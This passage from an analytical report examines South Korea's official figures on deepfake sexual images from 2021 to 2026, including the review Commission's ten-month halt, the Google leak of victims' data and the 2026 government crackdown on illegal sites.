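Court results are harder to find, and the best figures predate the emergency. 백 and 박 cite court data on 87 people prosecuted under Article 14-2 between June 2020 and June 2024. Of these, 34 received suspended prison sentences, 24 went to prison and 14 paid fines. The data don't cover the suspects police caught in the crackdowns, many of whom were young enough for the juvenile system.

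Police still had trouble getting data from foreign platforms. They sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platforms and received replies to about 15,466, or 58 percent, according to figures presented at the Amnesty forum. Some of those replies may not have identified anyone. Cho Seung-no, a cybercrime investigator with the Seoul police, urged South Korea to join the Budapest Convention, a treaty that helps countries obtain electronic evidence from each other. The Council of Europe invited the country to join in 2023, but it hasn't done so.

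### Comparing the counts

All three bodies recorded a sharp rise in 2024, as the figures that 백 and 박 collected show:

| Year | Commission: correction requests | Center: deepfake cases | Police: reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,913 | 176 | 156 |
| 2022 | 3,574 | 212 | 160 |
| 2023 | 7,187 | 423 | 180 |
| 2024 | 23,107 | 1,384 | 964 (to 25 October) |

The Commission, the Center and the police count different things. The Commission counts pieces of content, and one image can appear on many pages. The Center counts the kinds of harm that victims report, and one victim can report several. A police case can involve many images, victims and suspects, so the table does not show that police investigated only 4 percent of the deepfakes the Commission acted on.

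Even figures from a single body can be hard to compare. The Center's other total for 2024, 1,807 deepfake victims, comes from an August 2025 release whose title refers to "the past year." It may therefore cover the 12 months to August 2025, which would help explain why it is higher than 1,384.

The police release on the second crackdown causes similar confusion. Police asked the Commission to delete or block 36,135 videos of all kinds and made 28,356 referrals to the Center. Financial News counts the referrals as victims, while The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 3,557 for Cyber Sexual Violence... Half of Suspects Are Teenagers* counts them as cases. The Center helped only about 10,000 people a year, so "cases" is almost certainly right.

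The police, the Center and the Commission can produce very different counts for the same case. In the Inha University case near Seoul, according to 백 and 박, 15 men used photographs of 17 women students to make about 90 deepfakes, which they shared about 270 times on Telegram. The police could record one case with 15 suspects, the Center could record 17 victims, and the Commission could record up to about 270 items if it reviewed every post.

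## The halt in reviews in 2025 and the changes of 2026

The Commission's reviews stopped in mid-2025 because members' terms had expired and too few members remained to decide cases. The gap lasted ten months, and 69,000 items of digital sex crime content went unprocessed, according to Pressian's *디지털 성범죄 대응, 차단 넘어 피해자 회복에 초점 맞춰야* (2026). Kim Byung-joon, a team leader at the Commission, said at a forum held by Amnesty International Korea on 27 August 2026 that staff had heard victims' suffering and could do nothing for them.

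The halt ended in March 2026. All nine members of the renamed Commission met for the first time on 12 March and chose Ko Gwang-heon, a former newspaper chief executive, as their nominee for chair, according to Digital Today. Digital Today reports nine months without reviews and Kim reports ten, so the halt began in May or June 2025.

Kim blamed the halt on the expired terms, while a Pressian headline from 25 September 2025 blamed it on the resignation of the chair, Ryu Hee-rim. Both could be right, because a resignation is more disruptive when other seats are already empty. Ryu had left by 28 July 2025, when Financial News' *Police Forward Former Broadcasting Commission Chair Ryu Hee-rim to Prosecution* (2025) called him the former chair.

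Kim's 69,000 is the best figure for the whole halt, though it covers every kind of digital sex crime content. Monash Lens' *The paradox of digital safety* dates the shutdown to mid-2024, with more than 12,000 images waiting. The year is almost certainly a mistake, since the Commission made far more correction requests for deepfakes in 2024 than in any earlier year. The 12,000 is probably an earlier count of the same backlog. A ZDNet Korea headline of 26 September 2025 mentions over 7,000 reports, but this may be the year's total rather than the number waiting.

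A similar but shorter gap had occurred in 2021. Members' terms ended that January, the opposition party didn't disclose its recommended members, and 8,921 digital sex crime cases piled up, according to Cha in *'7.5-Month Gap' Broadcast Communications Review Committee, Solution for Late Launch*. The backlog in the next gap was nearly eight times as large. The parties fight over who sits on the Commission because it also reviews politically sensitive broadcasts, and victims of sexual images wait in the meantime. Cha also reported that in January 2022 the new Commission was seeking a change in the law to prevent such vacancies.

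### What the Center and the police could still do

During the halt, the Center could still send deletion requests and police could still investigate. In the six months from 17 November 2025, almost four of which fell within the halt, police caught 1,506 suspects in cyber sexual violence cases and detained 87, according to NewsTomato's *경찰, 사이버성폭력 1506명 검거…피의자 70% 이상 10·20대* (2026). That is about 250 suspects a month, compared with nearly 300 a month during the previous year-long crackdown. The halt probably doesn't explain the difference, since police can arrest suspects without a decision from the Commission.

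Only the Commission could issue correction requests or have foreign pages blocked, so when a foreign site ignored the Center, the page stayed accessible in Korea. Police requests about images of minors and platforms' questions about doubtful images also had to wait.

Human Rights Now interviewed Commission staff in September 2025, in the middle of the halt, so they were still at work. They could presumably still ask companies to remove material voluntarily, but such requests do little against the sites that cause the most trouble.

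The KMCC, the ministry-level regulator, launched in October 2025 but did not hold its first plenary until about six months later, according to Asia Economy's *Broadcasting, Media, and Communications Committee Holds First Plenary Session in Six Months*. Binding orders were therefore probably also unavailable for most of the halt.

### The Commission's figures for 2025 and 2026

Published figures for these two years are labelled differently. The Commission received 9,443 requests to remove suspected deepfakes in the first quarter of 2025, up from 3,541 a year earlier, according to MLex's *AI evolution leads to surge in deepfake sex-crime video cases* (2025). The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) reports 15,808 videos received for review in 2025 and 17,378 between January and August 2026. ZDNet Korea reports 19,197 correction requests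 as of October 2026.

These figures probably count the same thing, although they are labelled differently. The Korea Herald's totals for 2021 to 2023 exactly match the Commission's counts of correction requests, and its 2024 total differs by two. So the 15,808 "received" in 2025 are almost certainly correction requests. The Commission could not issue these during the halt, although reports would have kept arriving.

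On that reading, the halt explains most or all of the fall from about 23,100 in 2024. The first quarter of 2025 averaged about 3,150 a month, which would have made almost 38,000 over a full year. Only 6,365 came after March, about two months' worth at that pace, which fits a stop around the end of May. Monash Lens gives a total of more than 15,800 for January to July 2024. If that year is also a mistake for 2025, the Commission added practically nothing between July and December.

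Deepfakes may also have become less common on large platforms. Kim Hyun-ah (2026) reports in Edaily that companies including Naver, Google, Kakao and Meta removed or blocked about 141,000 illegal sexual items in 2025, 22.2 percent fewer than in 2024. The government attributed the drop to the companies' prevention systems. But the count also includes other illegal footage, and a gradual decline wouldn't explain why the Commission's requests stopped halfway through the year.

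*올해 상반기에만 디지털성범죄 3만 3869건 삭제·접속차단* (박, 2026) reports 33,869 correction requests for digital sex crime content in the first half of 2026, including 16,179 for deepfakes. The deepfake figure should probably be 15,179, which matches the 44.8 percent share the article gives for deepfakes. With 16,179, the categories add up to 34,869.

| Period | Deepfake items | Label in the source |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 9,443 | Removal requests received |
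| All of 2025 | 15,808 | Received for review |
| January to June 2026 | 15,179 (corrected) | Correction requests |
| January to August 2026 | 17,378 | Received for review |
| To October 2026 | 19,197 | Correction requests |

The 2026 total passed the 2025 total by August, and the lawmaker Lee Yeon-hee called for a close look at the response. The higher total isn't good evidence that deepfakes increased, because the Commission worked for only about five months in 2025 and began 2026 with a large backlog. It made about 4,200 deepfake requests a month from its first meeting in March to the end of June, then averaged 1,100 a month in July and August.

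The slowdown may mean that the Commission had worked through much of the backlog. Companies may also have been removing more material voluntarily, since they took 18,643 measures of their own in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as many as the year before. It's unclear what happened to all 69,000 items. The correction requests made in the first half of 2026 would have covered less than half of the backlog even if all of them had dealt with it. Some pages had probably disappeared by then, and others may not have met the legal test.

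These totals also give little information about students and other private individuals. The most common deepfakes in the first half of 2026 showed Korean celebrities such as pop idols, according to 박.

### The Google leak

On 26 August 2026 the Commission learned that Google had passed information about victims from deletion requests to an outside organization, which had published it on its website. ZDNet Korea's *구글서 디지털성범죄 피해정보 유출…방미심위 국제 공조* (2026) doesn't name the organization or list exactly what was published, but it explains that requests to foreign companies can contain victims' personal details as well as the Commission's findings.

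The Commission and the gender equality ministry asked Google and the website to delete the material. The Commission asked the website to take down 42 posts, 16 of which the ministry had submitted for review. It asked for the deletion of those 16 before the formal review, then requested access blocking. The Commission also wanted search terms connected with the Center removed, which suggests that the leak affected the Center's requests as well as the Commission's. It asked Google to remove related search results.

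On 12 September the Commission alerted three international networks of hotlines and regulators and asked whether other countries had seen similar cases. It also contacted the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States. It told 12 foreign companies, including Google, Meta, X and TikTok, as well as the network company Cloudflare, not to share or publish the information it sends them. Ko, the Commission's chair, called the leak a very serious matter.

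ZDNet Korea reports no reply from Google and doesn't say how many of the 42 posts came down. The leak matters beyond those posts because both bodies depend on sending foreign companies precise information about images, and a published request can lead strangers to the page a victim wants removed. This gives victims who already hesitate to contact the Center another reason to worry.

### The plan of 20 August 2026

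Six days before the Commission learned of the leak, the government announced that it would shift its focus to disabling the sites that host illegal sexual images, while still supporting deletion. A government official had argued for this in June in Seoul Shinmun's *디지털 성범죄, 삭제를 넘어 근절로* (2026), saying that deletion after the fact was not enough.

The plan came from a cross-government council that began work on 9 June, according to Edaily's *디지털 성범죄 대응 '원팀' 구축…범정부 협의체 첫 회의* (2026). 송 (2026) reported in *성평등부·경찰청, 디지털성범죄 매달 공동 대응…불법사이트 3만개 분석* that the Commission joined the ministry, the police and the KMCC at a meeting on 30 July. 백 and 박 hadn't listed the Commission among the members of the 2024 task force.

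The data came from the Center, which collected the addresses of 34,628 illegal sites through its deletion work between May 2018 and May 2026, according to iNews24's *정부, '불법사이트 특별수사팀' 신설...배너 수익원도 원천 차단* (2026). Of these sites, 6,683 still worked. Users in Korea could open 3,832 of them directly and the other 2,851 through a virtual private network (VPN), which gets around blocking. The government estimated that the 1,316 sites in Korean or with Korean categories held 2.15 million videos of Koreans. Some videos appeared with victims' names, jobs or contact details.

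Technical traces linked the sites into 385 groups, each apparently run by one operator, and some operators ran more than 20 sites. The sites' main income came from banner ads for gambling and prostitution. Police files on 126 sites showed criminal proceeds of about 30.4 billion won, an average of roughly 240 million won per site. These findings are a good reason to pursue operators, since one arrest could close several sites, while a deletion request removes one page.

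The measures are at very different stages:

| Measure | Status in late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Electronic review of illegal sites within 24 hours on average | In use |
| Police team of 20 for illegal sites | Due to start in the second half of 2026 |
| Joint requests to foreign hosting and network companies to cut off service | Planned |
| Treating copied or similar sites as already reviewed | The Commission is pursuing it |
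| New offense of opening an illegal site | Needs a change in the law |
| Ban on advertising on these sites | Needs a change in the law |
| Power for the gender equality minister to demand blocking | Announced, apparently not in force |
| Letting investigators enter sites to delete the originals | Under study |

송 (2026) reports the size of the police team in *불법사이트 3832개 국내서 버젓이 접속…정부, 20명 전담수사팀 가동*. Courts can currently punish a site's operator only as an accomplice of the people who make or distribute the images. The government's proposed offense would make opening a site a crime in itself, much as opening a gambling house already is. Seoul Shinmun's *성 착취물 사이트 개설만 해도 처벌* (2026) confirms that the government still has to get this change passed.

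The rule on copied sites is aimed at operators who move the same content to a new address after the Commission blocks their site. The Commission then has to begin again. If it could treat the copy as already reviewed, providers could block it sooner. The government also plans to pass Korean victims' complaints about uncooperative sites to the US Federal Trade Commission.

### The minister's emergency blocking power

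The new power would let the minister go directly to network operators about sites that persistently ignore deletion requests, without waiting for the Commission. The minister, Won Min-kyung, defends the whole plan by saying the government must disable the sites themselves so that nobody can make money from victims' images.

Kim Byung-joon's account of the halt is the best evidence in favor of the minister's power, although Kim wasn't arguing for it. A minister needs no quorum, so a political dispute over appointments wouldn't leave tens of thousands of items waiting. Speed is a weaker argument, because the Commission says it already handles these sites within 24 hours on average when it has members.

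Named critics have so far objected to the Commission's own powers rather than this one. In July 2026 a coalition including the digital rights group Open Net and the National Union of Media Workers warned that vague standards for reviewing hate speech could lead to excessive censorship, according to Edaily's *표현의 자유 위축 막아야* (2026). 양선희 and 김재영 studied the minutes of the Commission's 2010 reviews in *통신심의 실태에 관한 비판적 고찰* (2011) and argued that such reviews could chill speech as censorship does, even if they didn't meet its formal definition.

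Both criticisms would apply more strongly to a minister who blocks sites without review. Because the ministry also oversees the Center, it could be responsible for the deletion request, the judgment that a site had ignored it, and the demand to block the whole site. Limiting blocks to persistently uncooperative sites reduces the risk to lawful speech, but the North Korea Tech case showed that even a reviewed block can be unlawful. Requiring the Commission to confirm each block afterward would add a check while preserving most of the speed, but iNews24 mentions no such requirement.

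### Results by September

On 22 September the council reported that the number of active sites had fallen by 29 percent, from 6,683 to 4,736. Police had arrested 32 operators, shut down 66 sites and recovered 2.7 billion won, according to *불법 성착취물 사이트 29% 줄었다...운영자 32명 검거·27억원 환수* (박, 2026). For 16 of the sites, they also caught the developers and deleted the original videos. Won said this proved that the government could disable sites with servers abroad.

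The claim is convincing for those 16 sites, because deleting the originals does more than any block. But the 66 closures account for only about 3 percent of the fall of 1,947. The Commission had also asked for 5,077 sites to be blocked, but the original count of active sites included sites reachable only through a VPN. If the government counted the same way in September, blocking alone wouldn't have reduced the total.

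Some operators may have given up, and others may have moved. A site that changes its address disappears from a fixed list even if it reopens elsewhere the same day. Kim Jongcheol, who chairs the KMCC, acknowledged that users keep getting around blocks and that the same material keeps coming back. The current blocking system also doesn't work against newer encryption, so the government plans to introduce a different technique in the first half of 2027. Between 2027 and 2030, it wants to develop AI that finds sites, gathers evidence and predicts where they will reappear.

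None of these results separates deepfakes from other sexual images. In August, the Commission took a measure more specific to deepfakes, requesting the blocking of 64 sites that use AI to generate pornography or sexual deepfakes, according to Edaily's *실제 인물 사진으로 성적 딥페이크까지…AI 음란물 생성 사이트 64건 차단* (2026). Blocking makes some of the tools harder to reach, but it doesn't remove images already made.

Large platforms present a different problem from illegal sites. Ko told the National Assembly in October that big foreign platforms comply with about 90 percent of the Commission's requests and that X accounts for most of those that aren't met (서, 2026, *X 마약·성매매 게시물 방치…연말까지 개선 없으면 접속 차단해야*). This helps explain why Commission staff report high compliance while Kim Byung-joon says overseas sites rarely cooperate. The lawmaker Cho Kyung-tae wanted the government to consider blocking X if it didn't improve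 by the end of the year, but his complaint was about drug and prostitution posts.

### The new review unit and the detection agreement

On 31 August 2026 the Commission turned its digital sex crime bureau into a larger unit for electronic review. One team now handles sex crime reports from arrival to emergency response, which several teams used to share. Other teams in the unit deal with gambling, illegal finance, drugs and similar content, according to ZDNet Korea's *방미심위, 디지털성범죄·마약·도박 '전자심의' 전담 조직 만든다* (2026). Members will still meet in person to discuss defamation and other cases that need more thought.

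Fewer handovers should save time, but the reorganization doesn't protect victims from another vacancy. The Commission also plans to use AI in its review system and says it will seek more staff later.

The agreement of 25 June 2026 covers an earlier step, detecting deepfakes. The interior ministry agreed to share a detection model it had developed with the National Forensic Service. The gender equality ministry will use the model alongside commercial tools, and the KMCC will work with platforms on removal, according to Asia Economy's *Government to Use 'AI Deepfake Analysis Model' to Respond to Sexual Crimes*. Neither the Commission nor the police signed the agreement.

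The model may help staff sort suspicious videos and answer hosts that dispute a request. It will probably have little effect on total removals, since foreign sites usually refuse for other reasons. The signatories also promised to limit unnecessary copying and storage of victims' videos. Those rules didn't cover the information the government sends out with each deletion request, a weakness the Google leak exposed two months later.

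### Recovery and punishment

At the August forum, Kim Yeo-jin, who heads the Korea Cyber Sexual Violence Response Center, criticized how the government measures success. She said the government had spent ten years publicizing its deletion system and the number of images it removed, while victims got no redress and nobody could even identify the offender. Heo Min-sook, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, proposed measuring when victims' suffering ends and how quickly they return to ordinary life, Pressian reported.

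Their criticism applies to the September results, which count sites, arrests and money. Faster blocking is still useful, since a victim can hardly recover while new people keep finding the images. But a victim whose deepfake circulates in a private chat gains little from a 29 percent fall in public websites.

Cho Seung-no, the Seoul police cybercrime investigator, said the Supreme Court had recently ruled that putting a child's face on an adult's body doesn't make an image child sexual exploitation material. Under that ruling, prosecutors would have to rely on the ordinary deepfake offense, which has a maximum sentence of seven years. The ruling could also affect removal, because the police's duty to request deletion covers only sexual exploitation material of minors.
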